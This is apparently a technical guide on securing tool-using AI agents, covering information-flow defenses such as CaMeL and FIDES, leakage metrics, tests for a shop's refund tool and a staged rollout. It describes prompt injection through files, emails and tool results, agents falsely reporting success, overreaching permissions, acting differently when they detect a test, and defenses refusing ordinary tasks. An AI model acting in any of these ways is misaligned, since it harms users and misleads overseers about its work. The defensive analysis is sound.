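In the test, CaMeL refused to change the rent to 1,200, the correct amount, as well as to three incorrect amounts. This is probably because the correct amount also came from a file an outsider can write to. A label records only where a number came from, so CaMeL would need the user to confirm that the new rent is correct.

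Refusals like this one reduce the number of ordinary tasks agents complete. With Claude Sonnet 5, agents completed 86.6% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks without CaMeL and 64.9% with it. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, completion fell less, from 77.3% to 73.2%.

### Labels in FIDES and placeholders in Prompt Flow Integrity

Microsoft's FIDES lets the model plan as it goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. One lists who may read it, and the other shows whether it is trusted. In a more detailed version, the second label lists everyone who could have written the data. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

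```
readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
```

Suppose the customer and the staff may read an order record, but only the staff may read an internal note about suspected fraud. A summary of the record and the note may go only to the staff. If a stranger could have written part of the note, the summary is treated as partly written by the stranger.

FIDES then applies two rules before a tool call. The agent may send a message only if every recipient is permitted to read the data in it. An action with serious consequences may run only if trusted data alone led to it. The first rule wouldn't stop a planted instruction from triggering an email, but it would stop the email from carrying data to anyone not permitted to read it.

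If the model read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores such text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. To summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the agent would make these calls:

```
read_emails(number=3)                                    → #read_emails_0
query_llm(prompt="Summarize", input=#read_emails_0)      → #query_llm_0
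send_message(to=colleague, message=#query_llm_0)
```

A separate model without tools writes the summary. The main model chooses the recipient without reading the emails, so text in the emails can't change that choice.

Some tasks require the main model to have information from an email. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting request, FIDES can send the separate model a yes-or-no question and reveal only the answer. A one-bit answer is too short to contain a planted command, but many answers together could convey much more. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so a policy that permits such answers should also limit their number. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed it.

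Prompt Flow Integrity also replaces untrusted data with placeholders, such as `#DATA0`, and processes the text in a second agent with few or no privileges. The main difference is that it asks the user for approval when a task requires untrusted data in a sensitive operation, where a FIDES policy would block the call. It shows the user the data, its source and its destination. The user can also let the main agent follow instructions from an outside source, such as an installation guide. Prompt Flow Integrity can therefore support tasks that a strict ban would rule out.

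The table lists the three systems' results on AgentDojo. The tests used different models and different versions of the benchmark, so the results can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.6% | 64.9% | Would allow the calls that 16 of 609 attacks need |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 84.3% | 50.0% | None succeeded |
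| Prompt Flow Integrity | 81.4% | 61.9% | None succeeded, counting an alert as a block |

The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four environments. An ordinary agent with the same rules but no variables completed only 41.9% of tasks, so hiding the data in variables recovered some of the tasks lost to the rules. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent grew from 8 to 16 points. AgentDojo's checks counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged none to be a real breach.

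The FIDES evaluation also labeled as untrusted exactly the fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. An organization deploying an agent wouldn't have such a list, and an attacker could exploit any field it wrongly trusted. FIDES also doesn't stop someone from learning a secret by watching which tools the agent calls. An instruction in an email can still make the summarizing model return an empty summary, which FIDES doesn't block because the main model's actions stay the same and no private data leaks.

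The zero for Prompt Flow Integrity depends on its users, because Kim and colleagues counted an attack as failed whenever the system alerted the user, who might then refuse the request. People often approve even dangerous requests, so many of these attacks could succeed in practice. The system raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 if it had asked about every call. It also increased running time by 63% and nearly doubled token use.

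Most tasks that failed under Prompt Flow Integrity did so because the model misused the placeholders, which newer models may do less often. The file of landlord notices is a different problem, because labeling cannot make a task independent of an outsider if the task is to act on what that outsider wrote.

### Permissions that combine across several agents

A shop may divide permissions among several agents so that none can do much damage alone. Suppose one agent investigates claims and writes case summaries, a second reads the summaries and approves large refunds, and the first then pays the approved refunds. The second agent's approval relies on evidence written by the first, so it isn't an independent check. If planted text misleads the first agent, its summary can mislead the second.

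Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such arrangements before anyone runs them. His July 2026 analysis draws a map of which agents can influence which. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The analysis then looks for three patterns:

- An agent can influence the agent that approves its access, as in the shop's refunds.
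- An approving agent can influence the agent that uses the access it grants.
- A chain of agents reaches two areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as customer records and the public website.

A large company would have too many links to review, so Parisel keeps only those between agents whose permissions span distant parts of the organization. He defines the distance between two resources as:

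```
distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)
```

*D* is the depth, in the company's organization chart, of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* runs from 1 to 2 and rises with the sensitivity of the data. In Parisel's example, *F* is 1.75. A finance resource and an engineering resource share a division at depth 1, so the distance between them is 1.75 × 2⁻³, or about 0.219. Two resources in the same finance office, at depth 3, are 0.014 apart.

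His example sets the threshold for a link at 0.219 and separately limits each agent's reach to 0.5. One agent writes a risk report and puts evidence in a queue. A second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to release something the first agent wants. Both agents stay well within the 0.5 limit, but the analysis still flags the pair.

The threshold could hide the shop's problem, though. If both refund agents work in the same small department, their resources are close together, and the map may omit the link between them. A small company would need a much lower threshold, which would leave it more links to review.

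Parisel presents a theory without an experiment, so nobody knows how many of its warnings would point to real dangers. The theory shows that influence is possible, not that it has occurred. Its distance measure doesn't distinguish between reading a file and deleting it. Someone has to keep the map up to date as agents and permissions change.

### Measuring the access that is left over

*Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents misuse permissions under attack. Its test system, GrantBox, runs ten real MCP servers with 122 tools for cloud computers, databases, email and files. A language model wrote 100 ordinary requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious requests, each with a plausible reason.

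The attacks succeeded in 90.6% of cases when the agent decided each step as it went, and in 79.1% when it first wrote a plan. With planning, the rate for GPT-5 fell from 90.2% to 71.2%, while the rate for DeepSeek-v3 rose slightly from 85.8% to 87.8%. The attacks most easily led models into acts that looked minor, such as marking unfinished work as done. Models more often asked for confirmation before destroying data. Zhang and colleagues tested no defenses, so these rates apply to agents protected only by the model's judgment.

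Tests of defenses usually count successful attacks. A low count against a fixed set of attacks overstates protection, because those attacks may fail on newer models even without a defense, and a real attacker can try new ones. In the *Ajar* tests, AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked even on an unprotected agent.

Ajar instead measures the access that a defense leaves open, without running an agent. It replays the correct solution to a task and, at each step, checks whether the defense would allow other calls. In the rent task, these include reading another file, changing the wrong standing order and sending money to the attacker. Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 checks from AgentDojo's 97 tasks, including some for calls that the task needs.

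Each unnecessary call has a weight. A harmless read counts 1, a reversible action that affects someone else 3, an irreversible action on the user's own data 9, and an irreversible action that affects others or moves money 27. The main score is:

```
leakage = total weight of unnecessary calls allowed
          ÷ total weight of unnecessary calls offered
```

Suppose the shop tests its policy with three unnecessary calls: reading another of the customer's own orders, refunding the wrong order and emailing a stranger. Their weights are 1, 27 and 27 respectively. A policy that allows only the read has a leakage of 1/55, or 2%, while one that allows only the email has a leakage of 27/55, or 49%.

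A defense could score zero by refusing everything, so Ajar also reports the share of necessary calls allowed. These are the results with Claude Sonnet 5 making the defenses' decisions:

| Defense | Leakage | Necessary calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, which predicts what the user would allow | 8.1% | 96.1% | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | −21.6 points |
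| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 0.0 points |
| AC4A, which writes one policy per task | 11.1% | 71.5% | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | −3.4 points |
| List of the tools each task needs | 35.5% | 100% | Not measured |

The last row is a baseline that permits the right tools with any arguments. Its high leakage shows how much access remains even when a developer trims the tool list perfectly. Another baseline also fixed the exact arguments, using the benchmark's answers, and leaked only 0.2% while allowing 91% of the necessary calls. A real defense doesn't have those answers, but the result shows that tight permissions can still allow most of the work.

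Progent and AC4A have almost the same leakage, but the agent completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A.

Small differences in leakage mean little, because AC4A's score ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% in three identical runs and the uncertainty ranges of the first four defenses overlap. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels for necessary and unnecessary calls, and the rest follow from rules that Sharma and colleagues wrote. Auto mode's score covers only the calls that its agent agreed to attempt, and Anthropic built auto mode for programming, not for banking or travel.

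## What should a new tool pass before an agent may use it?

Suppose the shop launched its support agent with only `find_order` and `reply_to_customer`, and staff paid every refund by hand. The agent has worked well for months, and the shop now wants to add `issue_refund`. The shop first needs to know how much damage the tool could do, whether the agent will use it properly, and whether the agent will still answer delivery questions as well as it does now.

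### An intake record for the refund tool

Before testing anything, the shop should write down what it is about to approve. For a refund tool that reaches a payment company through MCP, the record might be:

```
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "owner": "Maria Keller, payments",
  "purpose": "Refund a customer's own order after a loss or return",
  "worst_effect": "Pays out the $3,000 daily budget wrongly",
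  "reversible": "No, once the money reaches the customer's card",
  "data": ["order total", "payment reference"],
  "server_version": "2.4.1",
  "definition_sha256": "9f2c41d8..."
}
```

The owner decides on changes to the tool and is the person to contact when it goes wrong. The shop works out the worst effect from the refund wrapper's limits, assuming that the model makes every bad decision the wrapper allows. This tool needs stricter tests than one that only reads orders because the shop can't easily get a refund back.

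The shop has to fill in most of the record itself. MCP lets suppliers add safety annotations, such as a label marking a tool as read-only, but many leave them out. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 400 servers at random from a registry of 24,135. Only 195 ran, and 58.8% of the 2,766 tools they offered had no safety annotations. An annotation is also only the supplier's claim. If the shop has the tool's code, it can check the claim against that code and records of test runs, as Betser and colleagues do in AgenTRIM.

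The last two fields tie the approval to one version of the tool, because an approved MCP server can change its tools, even during a session. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the server sends a notification, and the agent's program then fetches the new list.

The Center for Internet Security's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (April 2026) applies the center's general security controls to MCP. According to the summary in the center's *Securing the Integration Protocol*, the guide requires a list of permitted servers, signed software, and a recorded baseline of each server's capabilities. Organizations should compare servers with this baseline and block new capabilities by default.

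The shop can do the comparison with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a text and changes if the text is edited. Whenever the shop's program fetches the list, it calculates the hash of the tool's name, description and schema. If the hash differs from the recorded one, the program blocks the tool until Keller has reviewed the change. For a server on its own computers, the shop can also install exactly version 2.4.1. It can't do that for a remote server, because the supplier runs the code and may replace it at any time.

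A tool can change while its description stays the same. *Experience Rot* (2026) tests agents on tools that change silently, for example when a number from 1 to 4 keeps its range but takes on a new meaning. If the payment company switched its `amount` field from cents to dollars, a refund of 3,500 cents would become one of $3,500, and the hash would still match. The shop can guard against this by sending a few known calls to the supplier's test system every day and checking the results. The wrapper should also compare the amount on each receipt with the amount it requested.

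### Why the old tests have to run again

The model reads the descriptions of all its visible tools before every decision, so adding `issue_refund` changes what it reads even when a customer only asks where a parcel is. It might now refund a parcel that is a day late, which it could not do before. The shop therefore has to rerun its whole regression suite, a fixed set of tests that shows whether anything that used to work has broken.

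Experiments confirm that extra tools interfere with the choice among existing ones. In *HumanMCP* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the right tool 98.2% of the time from a list of 10, 92.4% from a list of 50 and 88.2% from a list of 100. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy fell by about as much. Both are old, small models. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found that with long lists, models also called no tool at all more often, in 19% of runs, up from 8%. A support agent that did this might answer a delivery question without looking up the order.

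The shop is adding only its third tool, so the tool's similarity to the existing two matters more than the total number. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) separated the two effects by giving the model four unneeded tools alongside the right one. When the four were random, the model's accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.5%. When they were the four tools in the library most similar to the right one, it fell to 69.75%. With the similar tools, the model also filled in the arguments less accurately, even when it had picked the right tool.

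Similar tools tend to come from the same supplier. In the random draw of MCP servers, 2.8% of tools had near-duplicate descriptions, and the tools in every duplicate pair came from the same server. A payment company might offer `issue_refund`, `reverse_payment` and `cancel_payment` on one server. The shop should enable only the one it has approved.

Moving the correct tool to a better place in the list is unlikely to stop models from confusing tools. *Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) measured how much attention models gave to each tool's description when they chose wrongly. In 80% of the failures, the model attended most to the correct tool and still picked another. Reordering or repeating the correct tool's description repaired at most 23% of failures. Adjusting the model's internal calculations repaired 59–91%, but a company that rents its model can't do this.

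Outsiders can exploit the same weakness in an open registry. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) added five look-alike tools to a pool of 300. The look-alikes did nothing useful, but their descriptions had markers such as "v2" or "[official]". In each of ten rounds, another program revised the look-alikes based on the agent's last choice. The researchers concluded with 95% confidence that the agent would choose acceptably in all ten rounds no more than about 20% of the time. This measure is strict because an agent that was right 85% of the time in each of ten independent rounds would also score about 20%. The models were small, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

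A new tool can also improve how an agent does a task it could already complete. *AT-AT* (2026), a method for rewriting tools automatically, added a lookup called `get_line_by_phone` to a simulated phone company. Without it, an agent that had to turn on roaming asked the customer which of three lines to use and then checked two of them. The agent that had the lookup went straight to the right line. Both runs ended with the correct result, so a test of the result alone would have missed the difference. The shop should record which calls the agent makes as well as whether it succeeds.

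### Showing the model fewer tools

An agent with hundreds of tools can search for the ones it needs instead of reading every description at the start. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that in internal tests on large tool libraries, accuracy rose with tool search from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. OpenAI tested tool search for GPT-5.4 on 250 tasks from *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that uses real MCP servers and includes plausible wrong tools in each task. VentureBeat reports that with 36 servers connected, search cut token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged.

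The benefit depends on which tools the search returns. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) compared six ways of choosing them from a library of 100 simulated tools, using 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. The table gives averages over four models.

| What the model sees at each step | Tools visible | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
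| The ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| The five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Every tool whose inputs are known | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Every tool on the shortest route to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Only the next tool on that route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Selecting tools by keyword matching worked worse than showing the agent every tool. To move a dentist appointment, for example, the agent first has to search for the event, but the wording of the request more closely matches `update_event` or `create_event`.

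The 99% rows show what is possible with perfect information. Babu and Iyer had written down what each tool needs and produces, so their program could work out the right order, and a model that sees only one tool is unlikely to choose the wrong one. Stronger models needed less help. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task with all 100 tools visible, while Claude 3.5 Haiku's completion rate rose from 48% to 94% when it saw only the next tool.

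A short list can also leave out the tool the agent needs. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a program to vary the length of the list with the request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from these lists and 87.1% from a fixed list of five. But in one test with 370 tools, the varying lists averaged 1.4 tools and contained the right one 85.0% of the time, compared with 97.5% for fixed lists of five.

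Anthropic expects little benefit from tool search with fewer than ten tools, so the shop can show the agent all three. A company that uses search has to test the search too, because a new tool can displace an existing one from the results. In the experiment by Yeon and colleagues, near-duplicates displaced the correct tool in 89% of trials within ten rounds.

### A test suite for issue_refund

The existing tests show whether the agent still does its earlier work. The shop also needs tests for refunds, which it can run against a copy of its database and a simulated payment service.

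| Kind of test | Example | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Needs the tool | A $60 kettle came back to the warehouse | One refund of $60, and the customer hears about it |
| Must not use the tool | A customer asks about a parcel that is a day late | No attempt at a refund, and a correct delivery date |
| Forbidden arguments | A customer asks for $90 on a $60 order | The wrapper refuses $90, and the agent offers what the rules allow |
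| Tool failure | The payment service pays but its reply gets lost | Exactly one payment |
| Planted instruction | A tracking note tells the agent to refund another order | No payment and no email to an outsider |

Developers tend to write plenty of tests for the first row and few for the second. An agent tested only on refunds it should pay could do well by refunding everyone. Tests work best in pairs, one from each row, that differ in one fact. For example, the delivery company reports the parcel lost in one test and at a depot in the other.

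The failure tests matter because temporary errors often lead agents to use more powerful tools than they need. How often this happens varies with the kind of work, so the shop should simulate failures in its own tools. Yang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v3.2 overreached in 46.4% of infrastructure tasks but only 25.4% of programming tasks. The shop should also plant instructions in both tool results and tool descriptions, since some models resist instructions in one but follow them in the other. The AgentDojo benchmark has attacks to start from.

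The wrapper needs tests of its own, and these don't require a language model. The shop can call the wrapper directly with forbidden arguments such as a negative amount or another customer's order. It should also have a program generate cases that nobody thought of, a method called property-based testing:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    order = random order with a price, an owner and earlier refunds
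    calls = random refund calls, some repeated, some simultaneous
    run the calls through the wrapper
    check that total refunds never exceed the price paid
    check that only the owner's sessions led to payments
    check that the service paid each idempotency key at most once
    check that every call within the rules succeeded
```

Without the last check, a wrapper that refused everything would pass. That check could also have caught the bug in the experiment by Reddy and colleagues, where one gate kept blocking requests that the agent had already corrected. When a check fails, the testing program looks for a smaller case that fails in the same way, such as two simultaneous refunds of $35 on a $60 order. The shop should also run the tests on a copy of the wrapper with the lock removed, to confirm that they detect the missing lock.

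### Checking the database as well as the reply

An agent may tell a customer that a refund is on its way when it hasn't issued one. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 public runs on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. They presented the task as done in 36% of those failures and were honest about the failure in 44%, while the other 20% were ambiguous. Agents falsely claimed success in 47% of retail failures but only 3% of telecom failures.

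A test should therefore compare the database at the end of the run with its expected state. The comparison has to cover the whole database, because an agent could refund the right order and also change someone else's address. The shop should check the log of outgoing emails in the same way.

Checking the database alone isn't enough either, because some tasks have no correct change to make. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) values the database comparison in the original τ-bench because it measures success unambiguously. In one task, however, the agent should look up a ticket, see that it is non-refundable and refuse to cancel it. An agent that does nothing leaves the database in the same state and passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a do-nothing agent scored 38% on the airline tasks and 6% on the retail tasks.

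*τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor, has separate checks for the state of the database, the information the agent gave the customer, the actions it had to take, and criteria written in ordinary language. For the late parcel, the shop would check that the agent called `find_order`, made no payment, and included the delivery date from the record in its reply.

### How many runs are enough?

The same agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. If it succeeds with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds *k* times in a row is:

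```
pᵏ        for example, 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66
```

An agent that handles a broken kettle correctly 95% of the time has a 66% chance of handling eight such cases without a mistake. The τ-bench family reports this measure as pass^k, which *CAST* (2026) defines as the probability that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed, averaged across tasks.

Because pass^8 is averaged over tasks, it can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed in 95% of runs on 100 tasks. One succeeds 95% of the time on every task, so its pass^8 is 66%. The other always succeeds on 95 tasks and always fails on five, so its pass^8 is 95%. The shop can repair the second agent by looking at those five tasks, or stop giving it those tasks, whereas the first agent might fail on any task.

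For dangerous failures, the shop hopes to see none at all. Suppose 300 attacks with planted text all fail. If the true failure rate were *q*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

```
(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n        for n = 300, q ≈ 1%
```

After 300 clean runs, attacks could therefore still succeed as often as one time in a hundred. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the shop would need 3,000 clean runs. One failure in 300 runs would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. The Clopper-Pearson method, which Yeon and colleagues use, gives exact limits for any number of failures.

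The runs have to be independent samples of what the shop is worried about. Running one attack 300 times gives a good estimate for that attack but little information about others. Real attackers also choose what works, so even testing 300 different attacks can't establish an upper limit on what a skilled person might achieve.

To find out whether the new tool has harmed the old work, the shop should run the same tasks with and without it and compare them one by one. Suppose it has 500 old tasks, with these results:

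| | Succeeds with `issue_refund` | Fails with `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without it | 432 | 18 |
| Failed without it | 6 | 44 |

The success rate has fallen from 90.0% to 87.6%. If the shop treated the two rates as coming from unrelated sets of tasks, a standard test would give a *p*-value of about 0.23, and the drop could easily pass for chance. But 476 tasks had the same result both times and carry no information about the change. McNemar's test uses only the other 24. If the new tool made no difference, each of these would be as likely to break as to be repaired, like a coin toss:

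```
p = 2 × (chance of 18 or more heads in 24 tosses) ≈ 0.023
```

A split this uneven would arise by chance only about once in 44 comparisons, so the new tool has probably made the agent worse at its existing tasks. Few public benchmarks are large enough to detect such a change. At the same rates on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, the agent would fail about four tasks it used to pass and pass one it used to fail, which gives a *p*-value of 0.38.

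### Which results should block the release?

Some failures should stop the release however rare they are. If the wrapper pays more than the price of an order, pays on another customer's order or pays twice, it has a bug, even if its average results are good. The same applies if planted text causes a payment or sends private data to a stranger, because one such run proves that it can happen.

The protection has worked if the wrapper refuses a harmful call that the model attempts, such as a $90 refund on a $60 order. The shop should still count these attempts and find out why if they become more common, because a model that keeps making them will get one through if the limits contain a mistake.

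The team must not respond to a failed security test by running it again. An agent that gives in to 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of resisting all 300 in a test, so a team that kept rerunning the test would eventually see a perfect score. A zero-failure rule also rewards small test suites, because fewer tests find fewer failures. The team should therefore set the number of runs before testing starts.

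Ordinary mistakes need a limit set in advance. Suppose the shop will accept a loss of up to two percentage points on the old tasks in exchange for automatic refunds. The measured loss in the example was 2.4 points (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 4.3), so the tool shouldn't go live yet. A statistically insignificant loss wouldn't be enough to approve the tool either, because a small test suite can miss a large loss.

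The 18 broken tasks are also worth reading. If the agent refunded a late parcel in 15 of them, a clearer description of `issue_refund` or a stricter rule in the wrapper may fix most of the loss. After the fix, the shop has to run the whole suite again.

### Can a model grade the tests?

Code can check a balance or look for a date in a reply, but it can't easily judge whether the agent gave an honest and understandable reason for refusing a refund. Developers often give such questions to another language model, which can grade thousands of conversations overnight.

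The shop should first compare the grader with people. Two members of staff could grade the same 200 conversations separately and discuss their disagreements. If they often disagree, the question is too vague for the model as well. The shop then needs to count separately how often the grader approves bad conversations and how often it rejects good ones. If 190 of the conversations are good, a grader that approves everything agrees with the staff 95% of the time and catches none of the bad ones. A better sample would include many known failures.

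*Counsel* (2026) is a dataset for testing graders of agent runs, based partly on τ-bench's retail tasks. *MCP-Atlas* notes that style can affect a grader's scores, so a long answer may score differently from a short one that is equally correct. The shop should compare the grader with people again whenever it changes the grader's model or instructions. Security tests should use code wherever possible, as AgentDojo's do.

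The tests themselves contain mistakes. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a set of customer-service tasks with emotional customers, reports correcting 101 of its 580 tasks after a review of all of them by hand. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that even after revisions, τ-bench still contains tasks that nobody can solve or that have more than one right answer. It also criticizes how τ-bench combines its scores, which makes some models look better than they are.

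A few quick checks find many of these faults. An agent that does nothing should fail nearly every task, and so should one that refunds every order. A recorded correct solution should pass when a program replays it. If every model fails a task, a person should attempt it with the same tools, a check that *τ-Emotion-Bench* used on a selection of its tasks.

### Agents that fit the test or recognize it

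A test suite becomes less useful as developers work with it. Each time a test fails, someone adjusts the agent's instructions until the test passes, and after a year the instructions may suit the 500 test customers better than real ones. Training can have the same effect, and may have done so when Yang and colleagues trained models on the script their test used.

The shop can keep a second set of tests hidden from the developers and run it only before a release. If the agent does much better on the open tests than on the hidden ones, the developers have fitted the agent to the open ones. Once they use a hidden test to fix a problem, it belongs in the open set, and the shop needs a new hidden test. Recent customer conversations, with names and addresses changed, are a good source of these tests.

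A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in real use. A customer called Test User or an order numbered 12345 is an obvious clue, and a payment service that responds instantly is a subtler one. Public tasks, such as those in τ-bench, may have been in the model's training data. The model's written reasoning sometimes mentions a possible test, but a model can also react to the clues without mentioning them.

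To estimate the effect, the shop could write two versions of the same 300 tasks, one realistic and one plainly artificial, and compare the agent's results with McNemar's test. If the agent attempts more forbidden refunds in the realistic version, scores from artificial tests make it look safer than it is. If the results match, the realistic version may still contain clues that it is a test, which the developers overlooked. The wrapper's tests don't have this problem, since its code applies the same rules to every call. The best remaining evidence about the model's decisions comes from real customers' requests, at first with payments switched off.

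## How is a tool's scope widened after release, and taken back?

The refund tool has passed its tests, and the shop can now try it on real customers. An approval during a conversation adds access for one refund and then expires, but a change to the shop's standing template affects every later conversation. The shop should therefore change the template in small, reversible steps.

### The dimensions of scope

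A tool's scope has several parts, and the shop can set each one separately:

| Dimension | Narrow setting | Wider setting |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Refund lost parcels | Also refund damaged goods |
| Objects | Orders of 500 customers | Orders of all customers |
| Amount | Up to $20 | Up to $50 |
| Rate | 20 refunds an hour | 40 refunds an hour |
| Duration | Permission lasts 90 days | Permission lasts a year |
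| Human review | Staff approve each refund | Staff check a sample afterwards |

The shop should widen one limit at a time. Suppose it raises the cap to $50 and opens automatic refunds to all customers on the same day, and serious errors rise from one a week to six. The shop can't tell whether the larger refunds are harder to judge or the new customers include fraudsters, so it has to undo both changes. Raising two limits together can also increase the possible loss more than raising one. Doubling the cap doubles the most the agent can lose in an hour, while doubling both the cap and the hourly rate quadruples it.

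Human review needs its own row because a comparison of permitted calls can miss changes to it. Progent's solver looks for calls that a new policy allows and the old one didn't. If the shop stops requiring approval for $15 refunds, the agent can make the same calls as before, so the solver would find no expansion unless the policy also recorded which calls need approval. An Amazon Web Services framework, summarized in AWS News Feed's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (2025), makes a similar distinction between agency, the actions an agent may take, and autonomy, the freedom to take them without a person.

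### Five steps for the refund tool

Before starting, the shop has to define which errors it will count. A serious error is a refund that a careful employee would not have paid, or one that is more than $5 too high. Wrongly refusing a refund is an ordinary error, because staff can still pay it later. The figures below are examples.

| Step | Entry test | Loss limit | Condition for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
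| Replayed cases | The release tests are passed | $0 | Any serious error: fix it and run all cases again |
| Shadow runs | 500 past cases without a serious error | $0 | Three serious errors in 100 cases |
| Drafts approved by staff | 300 live cases with at most one serious error | $1,500 a day, if staff approve every bad draft | Three serious errors in 100 drafts |
| Automatic refunds up to $20 for 500 customers | 600 clean, independently reviewed drafts of $20 or less | $2,400 in six hours | Three serious errors in 100 refunds, or any wrapper failure |
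| Automatic refunds up to $50 for the same customers | 600 clean, independently reviewed drafts of $20 to $50 | $6,000 in six hours | The same, with a return to $20 |

In the replayed cases, the agent handles past conversations and the shop compares its decisions with those of the staff. The shop has to restore each order to its state at the time, because today's record may already show the refund, which would reveal the staff's decision. If the agent asks for a photo of the broken kettle and the employee never did, the replay has to stop because there is no recorded reply. Replays therefore mainly test the agent's first decisions. The staff also made mistakes, so someone should read each disagreement before counting it against the agent.

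In a shadow run, the agent works on today's cases alongside the staff, but none of its actions take effect. The refund wrapper performs all its checks, then returns a simulated receipt without contacting the payment service, because the model might treat an empty response as a failed payment and try again. Shadow runs include current products, prices and complaints that the old cases may lack. They reveal little about fraud, since nobody gains by deceiving an agent that can't issue refunds.

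Next, the agent drafts refunds for staff to approve. It should draft refunds of every size up to the shop's $100 limit, including those it won't pay by itself for months. The shop can then collect evidence about larger refunds while people still decide on them.

The first automatic refunds go to 500 customers chosen at random. Choosing loyal customers would be safer, but the results would show less about everyone else. The group stays the same throughout, and all other refunds still go to staff as drafts.

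Reversal conditions should catch real problems without reacting to every chance error. If the true rate of serious errors is 0.5%, about 1.4% of batches of 100 will contain three or more by chance. But a single payment that goes to another customer's order, exceeds the balance or duplicates an earlier one should stop all automatic refunds, because it means the wrapper has a bug.

After a reversal, people have to do the work again. If the shop has already let its refund staff go, it will hesitate to switch the agent off in the busy weeks before Christmas, when errors are likely to cost the most. It should keep enough trained staff to take over until the new step has proved stable.

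### How much can the agent lose before someone stops it?

At the last step, the cap is $50 and the wrapper allows 20 refunds an hour. Suppose the shop needs six hours to notice a problem and stop the payments. The most it can lose is:

```
cap × refunds per hour × hours until payments stop
= $50 × 20 × 6
= $6,000
```

This assumes that every refund is wrong and for the full amount, so it holds however badly the model behaves, provided the wrapper works. It covers only the money, not the harm a leaked address would cause.

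The shop's existing budget of $3,000 a day may reduce the $6,000 loss. If all six hours fall on one day, the wrapper stops paying after three hours and the loss is $3,000. If the trouble starts at nine in the evening, the agent can spend one day's budget before midnight and another afterwards, so the loss is still $6,000. Counting the budget over the last 24 hours, instead of resetting it at midnight, limits the loss to $3,000 in both cases.

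Six hours may be optimistic. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by the security vendor Trellix. Most of them counted AI agents as insiders, and they estimated that their companies took about seven hours to detect an insider incident and eight more to respond. Over those 15 hours, the hourly limit alone would allow a loss of $15,000. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026) reports that 32% of the organizations surveyed could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and manual work. Both surveys rely on people's own estimates and come from companies that sell faster detection, so the shop should measure its own time in a drill.

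How quickly the shop notices also depends on the kind of error. An alarm can detect a sudden burst of refunds, but a few believable wrong refunds a day won't trigger it, so someone has to review refunds to find them. Suppose the agent pays 20 refunds a day and its rate of serious errors rises to 5%. Staff will see about one serious error a day if they review every refund, but only one every ten days on average if they review one in ten. Reviewing every automatic refund is therefore worth the effort in the first weeks of each step.

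### How many clean cases are enough?

Before the agent pays without approval, the shop wants to show that fewer than 0.5% of its refunds are serious errors. By the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure, it needs:

```
3 / 0.005 = 600 cases
```

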